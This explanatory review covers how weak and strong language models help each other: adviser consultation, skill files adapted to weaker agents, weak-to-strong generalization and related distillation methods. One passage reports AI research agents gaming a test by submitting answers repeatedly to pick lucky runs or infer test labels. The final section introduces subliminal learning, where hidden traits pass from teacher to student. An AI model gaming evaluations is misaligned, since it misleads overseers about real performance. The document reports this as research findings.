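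score = (1 if the task succeeds, otherwise 0) − κ × number of consultations

where κ is the price of one consultation. For each situation, the controller averages the scores that followed asking and the scores that followed not asking, counting only the consultations from that point on. Afterwards it always chooses the option with the higher average. If asking raises the chance of success from 40% to 45% and κ is 0.1, for example, the advice isn't worth its price.

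The weaker model was Gemini 3 Flash with little reasoning, and the adviser was Gemini 3.1 Pro with a lot of reasoning. The table gives success rates for each model alone, then the results of combining the two models.

| Tasks | Weaker model alone | Adviser alone | Gap recovered | Cost, as a share of adviser alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 18.0% | 62.0% | 68.2% | 48.1% |
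| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 21.3% | 51.3% | 44.4% | 40.9% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 72.5% | 98.3% | 80.6% | 34.5% |

On the software repairs, advice raised the weaker model's success rate to 48.0% at a total cost of $22.09. RouteLLM, which assigns each whole task to one of the two models before work begins, reached 30.0% for $25.03. This suggests that asking the stronger model for advice a few times, at the right moments, helps more than handing it some tasks completely. Each test used only 40 or 50 tasks, though Sowietzki and colleagues repeated it three times.

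### After the adviser leaves

This method doesn't change Gemini 3 Flash's weights, so without the adviser and with an empty context, the model should again succeed on about 18% of software repairs of the same difficulty. Advice of this kind is therefore partial delegation, because the improvement disappears when the teacher is switched off. The controller retains only what it learned about when to call the adviser.

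The adviser can be a small model. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes one that learns from another model's past failures how to write advice for it. Success is measured by how much better the advised model does on the same input with the advice than without it, so by definition the gain disappears when the adviser is removed, and the lasting knowledge is in the adviser's weights.

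Advice can remain useful without the stronger model if someone saves it or trains the weaker model on it. A developer could turn the suggestions that worked into a skill file, which is easy to reuse but has all the usual problems of finding and loading skills. The developer could also fine-tune the weaker model on its successful advised runs. The benefit of Kang and colleagues' first-thought prefix lasted in this way, because their student models had trained on trajectories that began with it. However, the training has to aim at independence. Sowietzki and colleagues mention SWE-Protégé, a system that trains a small software agent to recognize when it needs an expert and to act on the reply. That makes the agent better at using help, but only a test on new tasks without the expert would show whether it has also become better at the work.

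## Fitting instructions to the model that will use them

A skill file that helps a strong model can make a weaker one perform worse. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave weak agents skill files that had raised a strong agent's scores on the same kind of task. In six of eight tests, the weak agents did worse with the files than without them. The files came from public collections and included Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill, so ordinary users probably run into the same problem.

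### Steps that the text leaves out

Lan and colleagues suspect that a strong agent takes steps its instructions don't mention, such as looking through a spreadsheet before changing it and reopening the finished file to check the result. A weak agent given the same instructions would make the edit and stop.

If this is right, writing down the missing steps should help. The researchers automated the process. The strong agent attempts 20 training tasks with the original skill, up to five times each, and they keep the tasks it solves. The weak agent then attempts the same tasks. Another model divides both agents' trajectories into steps and labels each step with a role from a fixed list (setup, execute, validate, recover, output or other) and a short description. It labels both trajectories together so that the same step gets the same description in each.

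Software then pairs up the steps, keeping them in order, to get the lowest total penalty it can find. A pair adds 0 if both labels match, 0.5 if only the role matches, 0.75 if only the description matches, and 1 if neither does. Each unpaired step also adds 1.

distance = cost of all pairs + number of unpaired steps

normalized distance = distance / (strong agent's steps + weak agent's steps)

In the study's worked example, each agent takes five steps and the distance is 4.0, so the normalized distance is 4.0 / (5 + 5) = 0.40. These two invented runs give the same result:

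| Strong agent | Weak agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Setup: read the whole sheet | Setup: read the first few rows | 0.5 |
| Setup: find the last row to fill | – | 1 |
| Execute: write formulas | Execute: write fixed numbers | 0.5 |
| Validate: check the edited cells | Validate: check that the file opens | 0.5 |
| – | Recover: rerun a failed command | 1 |
| Output: save a new file | Output: overwrite the old file | 0.5 |

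The distance measures how much the runs differ, but a useful edit depends on where they differ. A diagnosing model therefore looks for five kinds of gap: a missing step, a step done to a lower standard, an extra step that fails, steps in a different order, and a failure to open the right skill. It must quote evidence from the trajectories for each gap. It groups the gaps that recur across tasks and proposes edits, and another model makes all the edits in one pass. The weak agent retries the training tasks with the new file. After at most six rounds, the researchers keep the version that scored highest on 30 separate validation tasks.

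Later rounds can correct earlier edits. After one edit, GPT-4.1 mini regularly ran a script that recalculates the workbook but often checked little else. The diagnosing model found this problem in seven failed tasks. In one, the agent only confirmed that the file existed, and in another it read row 4 when the results belonged in row 3. The diagnosing model proposed a stricter rule that would make the agent reopen the saved file twice, once to check formulas and once to check values. The agent would have to check the target cells, several rows across the edited region, and one row or cell that should not have changed.

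### How much the adapted files helped

The table gives pass rates in percent. The strong agent was GPT-5.4 for the GPT models and a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion weights for the Qwen models.

| Tasks | Weak agent | No skill | Original skill | Adapted skill | Strong agent, original skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | GPT-4.1 mini | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 | 67.5 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 | 67.5 |
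| | Qwen3.5 4B | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 | 59.5 |
| Treasury documents | GPT-4.1 mini | 17.1 | 8.6 | 18.6 | 57.1 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 21.4 | 14.3 | 30.0 | 57.1 |
| Data analysis | GPT-4.1 mini | 74.7 | 68.7 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| | Qwen3.5 2B | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 | 74.0 |

GPT-4.1 mini made the largest gain, on spreadsheets. The adapted file closed 55% of the gap between its score and GPT-5.4's when both used the original file. Some of that gain would have come from any revision based on failures. EvoSkill, which revises a skill using only the weak agent's failed runs, raised GPT-4.1 mini to 36.5%, so comparing the model with a strong agent added 12 points. For GPT-5.4 mini, the comparison added only 1.5 points.

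The strong agent can use the adapted files too. GPT-5.4's score on spreadsheets rose from 67.5% to 76.5% with the file written for GPT-4.1 mini, and to 81.3% with the one written for GPT-5.4 mini. The 81.3% is a little odd, because a single run on the 200 test tasks can only give multiples of 0.5%. When both agents use the adapted file, GPT-4.1 mini is 28 points behind instead of 42. That closes a third of the gap, compared with 55% when only GPT-4.1 mini uses the file. GPT-5.4 mini falls slightly further behind, from 28 points to about 30. The adapted files help someone who has to run a cheap model, but they don't make it a substitute for the expensive one.

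Lan and colleagues think the strong agent benefits because it doesn't always take the unwritten steps. The adapted files may also contain things the agent didn't know. The file for GPT-5.4 mini has rules for averaging the latest few entries in a row with gaps, and for adding up cells such as A2 and B1 that combine a category letter with a number. These look like lessons from particular training tasks rather than steps a strong agent takes every time.

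The files still helped with a different kind of task, answering questions about tables and writing the answer into a cell. GPT-4.1 mini scored 44.4% with the original spreadsheet skill and 69.2% with the adapted one, while GPT-5.4 mini rose only from 75.6% to 77.6%. There is no score without a skill for comparison, so some of GPT-4.1 mini's gain may only reflect harm that the original file did.

### Missing steps or missing ability

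For the smallest models, adaptation mostly removed the harm done by the original skill. The 2-billion-weight Qwen model gained 14.7 points over the original skill, but 12 of those only brought it back to its score with no skill. The other 2.7 points amount to four more tasks out of 150. The 4-billion-weight model finished 4 points above its own no-skill score, or eight more tasks out of 200. Lan and colleagues accept that explicit steps do little for an agent that can't carry them out.

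Their distance measure also suggests that missing steps are only part of the problem. On spreadsheets, the original skill brought GPT-5.4 mini's procedure closer to the strong agent's, cutting the normalized distance by about half, from 0.227 to 0.111, but its score fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. A weak agent can take the right step but do it badly, and the labels used to measure distance record only that the step took place.

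Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a competing explanation in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*. From 607 tasks, they picked 103 where skill files helped stronger models clearly more than weak ones. In 86% of the weak models' failed runs with the file on these tasks, the model broke a requirement already in the file. They chose the tasks for this kind of failure, so the figure doesn't describe weak models in general. Across all 607 tasks, the files helped every model slightly, with no clear pattern by model strength.

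The two diagnoses are compatible, because a file can contain a requirement without the steps for meeting it. For example, it may require correct totals but omit the step of reopening the workbook and comparing them with the source data. The remedies are also similar. Yang and colleagues wrote a guide to rewriting skills for weak models, in which each requirement needs an action, a target and a condition for completion, with an independent check at the end. Three weak models scored 5.1 to 14.1 points higher after Kimi-K3, a strong model, rewrote the files with this guide. When the weak models used the guide to rewrite their own files, without seeing any failed runs, their average score fell from 29.4% to 27.1%. The rewriter saw each task before the weak model attempted it, so the gains don't show that the new procedures would work on other tasks.

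Even after the rewriting, an agent would sometimes correct a script without rerunning it, repeat a call that had just failed, or stop before writing the output file. The rewritten file already contained the right instruction, and a clearer version would probably not have helped.

### Finding a procedure and carrying it out

A model can work out a procedure that it is too weak to use. In *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026), models develop skills from their own attempts at training tasks. After each round, a model records what worked and what failed in a collection of notes, then uses the notes to propose a change to one skill. The harness keeps the change only if validation scores improve, but it always keeps the notes so that later proposals can avoid earlier mistakes.

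A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model developed a skill for answering questions about long Treasury documents, but using it lowered the model's own score from 30.2% to 28.5%. The same skill raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 42.1% to 52.9%. The small model tended to lose track of the skill's search instructions while working through the long documents and go back to its usual way of reading.

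The researchers also exchanged skills between models on other tasks. These are the results for spreadsheets, in percent, averaged over three repetitions of the whole process:

| Model using the skill | No skill | Skill from Qwen 4B | Skill from Qwen 27B | Skill from Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B | 14.6 | 21.1 | 33.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen 9B | 24.3 | 25.0 | 50.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen 27B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 76.0 |
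| Gemma 31B | 48.3 | 37.1 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.5 | 18.1 | 63.4 | 76.6 |

Gemini was the best of the three source models at these tasks without a skill, but the 27-billion-weight model's skill worked better than Gemini's for every model except Gemini. The smallest model's skill badly hurt Gemini's performance. It was full of workarounds for the small model's difficulties, such as keeping Python commands to a single line, and these stopped Gemini from writing one complete script. It also split the checking into so many small steps that Gemini could run out of turns.

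In mathematics, the small model's skill helped all five models. It raised Gemma's score from 33.9% to 73.1%, compared with 56.7% when Gemma used its own skill. Tang and colleagues conclude that a general procedure can pass from a weak model to a strong one, but a workaround for one model's weaknesses may harm another. The strength of the source model doesn't determine whether it will produce a general procedure or a workaround.

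### Gains in points and in percent

Weak models can gain less from a skill than strong models in points, but more as a percentage of their starting scores. The 27-billion-weight model's spreadsheet skill raised the scores of the three Qwen models, from smallest to largest, by 18.4, 26.2 and 40.9 points, or 126%, 108% and 100% of their starting scores. Tang and colleagues write some of their point gains with a percent sign.

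*SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports relative gains, which make the benefit to weak models look especially large. In its system, a model rewrites each of an agent's successful runs as code, with variables in place of particular objects, and divides the code into subgoals. It groups the subgoals that share a structure, writes one function for each group, and tests the functions on tasks it has not used. For example, two runs that found a book and a mug in different places in a simulated house might become one function that visits each location, opens whatever it can, and takes the object when it appears.

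GPT-4o made the functions, and six models used them unchanged. The table gives success rates in percent before and after the models received the functions, the gain in percentage points, and the relative gain the researchers report (in brackets).

| User | Household tasks | Gain | Web tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 61.2 → 91.0 | 29.8 (48.8%) | 10.1 → 18.7 | 8.6 (85.3%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 54.5 → 98.5 | 44.0 (80.8%) | 21.2 → 23.9 | 2.7 (12.8%) |
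| GPT-4o mini | 71.6 → 94.8 | 23.2 (32.3%) | 18.0 → 18.0 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 → 99.3 | 3.0 (3.1%) | 23.9 → 29.1 | 5.2 (21.6%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.8 → 98.5 | 6.7 (7.3%) | 32.5 → 33.7 | 1.2 (3.8%) |
| GPT-5 chat | 91.0 → 98.5 | 7.5 (8.2%) | 32.5 → 37.0 | 4.5 (13.7%) |

The biggest relative gain, 85.3%, is only 8.6 points in absolute terms. The weaker models gained far more than the stronger ones on the household tasks, where the stronger ones were already close to 100%. The web tasks show no clear pattern. GPT-5 chat gained 4.5 points from programs made by GPT-4o, which was weaker on those tasks, so the rule that a tool's maker should be stronger than its user has exceptions.

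The household results differ greatly from the small gains of Lan and colleagues' smallest models, probably because a program carries out its own steps. *SkillCraft* (2026), which also used executable skills, reports that those made by Claude worked on all eight hard test tasks for each of four models. When Guo and colleagues left their procedures as text, the success rate fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%. But the model using them was GPT-4o, which had scored 96.3% without help, so the test doesn't show whether a small model could have followed the text.

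### Whose attempts and whose writing

That study used only GPT-4o as the maker, so it can't show whether another model would have been a better choice. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) compared source models in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* and found that weaker ones were more useful. They used 382 workplace tasks, such as editing documents and querying databases. Skills based on one model's attempts led to scores between 36.0% and 59.4%, depending on the model, while combining attempts by several models raised the score to 73.1%.

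"Source" here means the model whose attempts supplied the evidence, which is narrower than its meaning in *WikiSkill*, and a different model could write the skills. Belikova and colleagues suggest that imperfect attempts contain more to learn from. *SkillMentor* (2026) reports a similar pattern among eight models. A weak model did worse with skills developed from a strong model's attempts than with skills developed from its own attempts, while a strong model often did almost as well with skills from a weak model's attempts as with skills from its own. This fits the hypothesis about unwritten steps. If a strong agent always checks its work, its attempts contain no failures from skipping the check, so the writer has no reason to mention checking.

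However, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, got the opposite result in a direct comparison. They had GPT-5.4 mini write one spreadsheet skill from the attempts of GPT-5.4, their strongest model on those tasks, and another from those of Qwen3.5 9B, their weakest. The skill based on the strong model's attempts helped all six models that used it, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. The one based on the weak model's attempts lowered some models' scores, including GPT-5.4's by 2 points. The comparison covered only one skill of each kind, on one type of task.

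Another of their experiments, which varied the share of successes among the attempts the writer saw, may explain the disagreement. Skills based only on failures were the worst, but the best mixture depended on the task. Spreadsheet skills benefited from more successes, while household skills did best with mostly failures, perhaps because a failed attempt shows which actions the simulated house doesn't allow. A weak model's mistakes could therefore be useful when combined with some successes. Pooling attempts from several models is an easy way to get both, which may be why it worked so well for Belikova and colleagues.

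The model that performs a task best doesn't necessarily write the best instructions for it. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, five models wrote instructions, called skills, based on attempts by the model that would use them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved only 25.0% of the spreadsheet tasks, but its skills raised the user models' scores by 5.9 points on average, the most of any writer. GPT-5.4 solved 37.2%, more than any other model, but its skills helped least, raising scores by 1.7 points. Across all five kinds of task, skills lowered the user model's score in about a quarter of the writer-user pairings.

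The model that writes the skills still has to be capable enough. Qwen3.5 9B could not reliably follow the writing procedure, so the researchers left it out. *Work2Skill* (2026) reports that both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 9B did better with skills written by GPT-5.5 than with skills written by Qwen, although Qwen remained far behind GPT-5.5 in either case. Among models that are capable enough, one from the same family as the model using the skills may be a better choice than a stronger one from another family. In *SkillCommit* (2026), Qwen3.5 9B gained 26.3 points from skills written by a larger Qwen model and 20.8 from skills written by GPT-5.4.

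The range of training tasks may matter more than which model writes the instructions. Belikova and colleagues had four systems, each built on a different model, revise a skill for making presentations. The revised skills led to scores of 57% to 65% when the systems had one training task and 79% to 88% when they had up to five. The test had only three tasks, but every system also did better with more training tasks when revising a spreadsheet skill.

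Adapting a skill file to the model that will use it helps even when the model that wrote it is very strong. *SkillRevise* (2026) gives results for 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved using skills it had written. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 6 of these tasks with no skill, 11 with GPT-5.5's skills, and 26 with skills revised specifically for it. Three other models, including Claude Opus 4.7, also did better with their own revisions than with GPT-5.5's skills.

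Reading a skill file is a poor way to predict whether it will help. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills for the same model and kind of task and asked which would work better. It was right 46.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the skills' effects differed by at least five points, it was right only 15.8% of the time, because the more polished text was often less useful. Developers therefore need to test each file with the model that will use it, including a run without the file.

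## Training a stronger model with a weaker one

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. People may end up supervising models more capable than themselves, such as a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which few people could check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by using a weak model in place of the human supervisors. When they trained a stronger model on the weak model's labels, it usually outperformed the weak model, a result they called weak-to-strong generalization.

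### A weak teacher and a ceiling

For each task, Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels. This weak teacher then labeled new examples, making some mistakes, and they fine-tuned a large model on its labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels and used its score as the ceiling, meaning how well the large model could do the task.

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

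If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5 of the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would recover none of it.

For a weaker student, gap recovered is measured on a scale from the untaught student's score to the teacher's. When the student is stronger than the teacher, the scale starts at the teacher's score and ends at the score the student could reach with better labels. This second scale leaves out the untaught student's score. If the large model in this example had already scored 78% with a good prompt, training on the weak labels would have made it worse, but the performance gap recovered would still be 0.5.

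### Language tasks, chess and reward modeling

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pre-training computation as the smallest. The tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language (such as whether a text is positive), chess puzzles, and reward modeling. A reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and developers use it to supply rewards in reinforcement learning.

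Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest teachers and over 40% with some teachers close to their own size. Unlike on the language tasks, larger students recovered a smaller share in chess. In reward modeling, the task closest to the original problem, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

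Burns and colleagues then added a confidence term to the student's loss. If a review's weak label is "positive" but the student leans strongly towards "negative", the term pushes the student further towards "negative". This raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student, but it slightly hurt the smaller students. A different method helped in chess: training in small steps, with each model labeling puzzles for a somewhat larger one. In reward modeling, students recovered another 10% to 20% of the gap if they first trained on the text of the answers without the preferences.

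### Labels that point to an existing ability

Burns and colleagues attribute these results to elicitation. A large model has already learned much about the task in pre-training, so the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets the sarcastic ones wrong. The large model could learn to judge whether each review is positive, which would match most of the labels, or to predict the small model's label, which would match all of them. It can already do the first, and the second is harder to learn, so with limited training it will tend to do the first.

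They found some evidence for this inside the student. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read an answer off a model's internal activity. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% on the untouched large model and 78% after the model had trained on weak labels. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to find. (Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.)

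If the ability comes from pre-training, a student with too little pre-training should fail. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on 471 versions of two models with about 7 billion weights, saved at different points in pre-training. Teachers with about a billion weights labeled which answers were more helpful or more harmless. The earliest versions did worse than their teachers. Later versions did better than their teachers, and then scores leveled off. On one dataset, a linear probe's accuracy on the student before this training explained about 90% of the variation in the student's final score. The experiment's design partly accounts for this, because Yao and colleagues froze the student and trained only a linear layer on top of it, so the student could only draw on what it already represented.

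*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) removes the teacher. A model labels the examples itself, choosing labels that seem to it to express a single consistent concept, and then trains on them. Models trained this way matched or outperformed those trained with human supervision, including an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. If a student can label its own examples this well, a weak teacher may contribute little more than the choice of task.

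There is also a theorem about how much a student can gain. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves, for tasks where a model predicts a number, that

teacher's error − student's error ≥ student's disagreement with the weak labels

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the trained student differs from the teacher's labels by 0.10, the student's true error is at most 0.20. The proof assumes that the student can construct the right answer from what it already represents, which is the elicitation explanation in mathematical form.

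But a student can also beat its teacher without having had the ability beforehand. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes simple networks with random features and no pre-training. In the best case, the student's error falls with the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. In other cases the student doesn't improve on its teacher at all. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) suggests that a student might not inherit every error because it has too few labeled examples to reproduce the teacher exactly. A positive performance gap recovered therefore doesn't prove elicitation. The case for elicitation in language models rests more on the probes, the early versions that failed and the students that needed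 no teacher.

### Copied errors, leaked answers and prompts

Students copy their teachers' errors. In the OpenAI experiments, they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. When the student was much larger than its teacher, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

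Larger students copied fewer errors, which is encouraging, but the result may not hold when the supervisors are people. Pre-training on human text gives a large model plenty of practice at predicting what people will say, right or wrong, while no one pre-trains it to predict a small model's mistakes. A model more capable than its human supervisors might therefore learn to predict what a rater would think more easily than it learns the correct answer.

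Burns and colleagues also worried that the pre-training data already contained the tasks, or something close to them. They ran one experiment without this problem, in which AlexNet, an early image classifier, labeled pictures for a model pre-trained on images without category labels. The student clearly outperformed AlexNet. It must still have learned what the objects looked like during pre-training, but it can't have seen the correct labels then.

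In mathematics, leaked answers are a more serious problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a public test, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the test, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that the model had memorized the test, though other researchers give different explanations. Whatever the explanation, rewards that carry no information about the right answers can apparently produce a large gain on an old test, so such a gain is poor evidence that a weak teacher taught anything.

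On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also tried putting five weakly labeled examples into the prompt instead of training on them. For the largest students, this worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning or better, though fine-tuning with the confidence term was generally better still. This suggests that training is less necessary and that the weak labels elicit skills the student already has, since five partly wrong examples can hardly teach a skill.

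A later Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, shows that the weak labels may need to contribute little. It used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights to teach one with 4 billion to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. That figure is probably too high, because the agents could submit answers to the test without limit, and some used this to pick lucky runs or work out test labels.

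One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that consistently separated the two answers, without using any labels. Such a pattern doesn't show which side means "better", so the method chose the side that agreed with most of the weak labels. It also used the weak labels in a short round of training. Another method relied heavily on judgments the student made before training. It worked in mathematics but failed on code, where those judgments were much less accurate. This is what one would expect if the student had little coding ability to draw out. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, and the gain was within the noise.

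### Adding the difference between two small models

Weak teachers have a more immediate use. Reinforcement learning is much cheaper on a small model than on a large one, so a developer might train the small model and pass the improvement up. Ordinary on-policy distillation is a risky way to do this, since it can drag a stronger student down to its teacher's level, as it did with JustRL. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, propose W2S-OPD, which passes on only the difference between two small models. At each position,

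target probabilities = softmax(z_large + α × (z₊ − z₋))

Here z_large is the scores a frozen copy of the student gives to the possible next tokens, z₊ and z₋ are the scores from the better and the worse small model, and α sets the strength of the change.

Suppose a large model has finished a calculation and can either answer or check its work. It scores "answer" at 2 and "check" at 1, which gives checking a probability of 27%. A small model scored them at 2 and 0 before reinforcement learning and at 1.5 and 1.5 afterwards, so the differences are −0.5 and +1.5. With α at 1, adding these differences to the large model's scores gives 1.5 and 2.5, and the probability of checking rises to 73%. The subtraction cancels whatever the two versions of the small model have in common, including many of their weaknesses. The student then trains on its own attempts with the usual on-policy loss, using these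 probabilities in place of a teacher's.

Yu and colleagues tried three pairs of small models with Qwen3 8B as the student. Each cell gives two average scores, the first on four mathematics competitions and the second on three programming tests. The student started at 17.0% in mathematics and 57.6% in programming.

| Pair of small models | Better small model, without hints | Student afterwards |
|---|---|---|
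| 4B after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8 / 61.5 | 51.8 / 60.9 |
| 4B and 0.6B | 14.9 / 54.8 | 23.0 / 58.8 |
| 4B with a correct hint and with a wrong one | 14.9 / 54.8 | 18.4 / 58.7 |

The first pair gives the most impressive result, but its small teacher was weaker than the untrained student only in size and was far better at mathematics. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the same teacher reached 46.5% in mathematics, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the new method. The second pair is a truer case of weak-to-strong transfer, because both small models were worse than the student. It added 6.0 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

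Much of the student's improvement probably came from an ability it already had. Yu and colleagues ran the student with Qwen3's thinking mode off, and turning that mode on greatly raised the mathematics scores of the same-sized Qwen3 model that Adhinarta and colleagues tested. After W2S-OPD training on mathematics alone, the student's score on graduate-level science questions also rose, from 38.9% to 56.5%. Mathematics problems can't have taught it that much science, but they could have led it to reason at greater length. The tokens that the first pair favored most strongly also fit this explanation, since 15.7% of them were in planning passages, compared with 8.6% of all tokens.

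Memorized answers are a less likely explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports signs that Qwen3 8B had seen some public test questions, though the signs were weaker than for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But the student's score rose from 9.0% to 43.1% on one of the four competitions that was held in November 2025, months after Qwen3's release.

### What the small models add

A student that can already do the task might improve just as much without a teacher. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without one in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, while testing their own method, OPRD. They used teachers with 4 billion weights to train students with 8 billion on a mathematics competition and two kinds of puzzle. The scores are averages over five points in training, so they depend on how fast the student learned as well as on its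 final result.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 44.0 |
| Student before training | 13.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 45.4 |
| Direct-OPD | 37.8 |
| W2S-OPD | 49.2 |
| OPRD | 60.8 |

Direct-OPD, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), uses the change in the small model's probabilities as a reward for the student. It did worse than having no teacher, and W2S-OPD did only 3.8 points better. Park and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, which may not have suited these tasks.

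OPRD starts from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which software checks the student's answers. It splits each update into a part that lies along the small model's change and a part that doesn't, and enlarges the first part by up to half. It does this even when the update runs opposite to the small model's change, so a student that finds a better way can move away from its teacher faster. The teacher can't help when the checks give the student no signal, for example because every attempt fails.

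One teacher solved only 29% of the logic puzzles, but its student soon solved about 88%. The OPRD student also wrote more like a student trained without a teacher than like the small teacher. Park and colleagues infer that the teacher speeds up the student's learning without changing its direction, and their results support this for OPRD.

Something useful does seem to pass from the small models, though. In *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) added the difference between two 1.7-billion-weight models' scores to a larger model's scores as it wrote, without training the larger model. They ignored increases for tokens to which both small models gave a very low probability. This raised a 4-billion-weight base model's average on three mathematics competitions from 13.6% to 33.0%. They then trained that model on the correct answers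 it had written with this guidance, and it reached 36.1% unaided. Training it on correct answers it had written without guidance gave only 20.8%, though there were just 209 of those, compared with 2,623 with guidance. Training it on correct answers from Qwen3 14B, which is much better at mathematics, gave 33.1%.

Yang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting where training adjusts only the student's final layer, the student can reproduce the small model's change exactly if and only if its existing features cover that change. It doesn't need to be able to reproduce the small model itself. This suggests that in W2S-OPD, the small models supply a preference for certain moves, such as planning or checking, and the student already has most of what it needs to carry them out.

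### Taking turns with a larger model

Unlike W2S-OPD, *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) leaves the student's weights unchanged and puts a small teacher's reasoning into the student's context. The teacher first trains with a frozen copy of its original self. The copy writes up to 128 tokens of reasoning, the teacher continues for up to 256, and they take turns until the reasoning ends. The frozen copy then writes the answer. If the answer is right, reinforcement learning makes the teacher's contributions more probable, so the teacher learns to write passages that help its partner. The larger student then replaces the frozen copy without any further training. The two models exchange plain text, so they can have different tokenizers.

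In one problem, a student with 4 billion weights had to find the area of an octagon inside a square whose perimeter was 108 cm. Working alone, it answered 526.5. When it took turns with a teacher of 1.7 billion weights, the teacher wrote that the octagon is what remains after cutting off the corners, and in its next turn the student correctly subtracted 729 − 162 = 567.

The averages are less striking. The table gives the same student's accuracy in percent on 128 mathematics questions and 128 reasoning questions.

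| Teacher | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 81.2 |
| Untrained | 93.0 | 79.7 |
| Trained alone by reinforcement learning | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| Trained by Allspark | 96.1 | 82.8 |

Allspark's training mostly stopped the small teacher model from lowering the student's scores. With the trained teacher, the student answered one fewer mathematics question and two more reasoning questions correctly than it did alone. The researchers had also used these questions to choose which version of the teacher to keep.

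Larger models gained more on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of colored grids. The teacher was Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion weights. It raised the best score of Inkling, which has 975 billion weights, from 78.1% to 81.6%. Kimi K2.6, from a different developer, gained 11.5 points. Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 17.7 points with medium thinking and 5.2 with full thinking.

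It's hard to say how much of this came from the teacher's reasoning. Liang and colleagues compared each student alone with the same student plus the trained teacher, but did not include an untrained teacher as a control. For Kimi and Nemotron, the harness also ended the reasoning and prompted for an answer when the pair reached the length limit, while a student working alone had to finish without this help. The teacher had trained on 904 puzzles from the same public collection as the 96 test puzzles, so it may have learned more about this kind of puzzle than the students had.

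Allspark never changes the student's weights, so any method it passes on lasts only as long as the shared text. The octagon exchange looks like elicitation, because a model that answers 97% of such questions can surely subtract four corners from a square when reminded. In other exchanges, the teacher did part of the work. In one, it supplied an algebraic substitution that the student used on its next turn. This is closer to delegation, although that student also solved the problem without the teacher.

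## Traits that pass to the student along with the skill

A student that trains on a teacher's output to learn a method may also pick up the teacher's traits, such as a preference, a habit of deleting files or a willingness to give harmful answers. Some traits appear visibly in the training text, where a filter can catch them. But in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described students that acquired a trait from text with no visible trace of it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

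### A preference passed on through numbers

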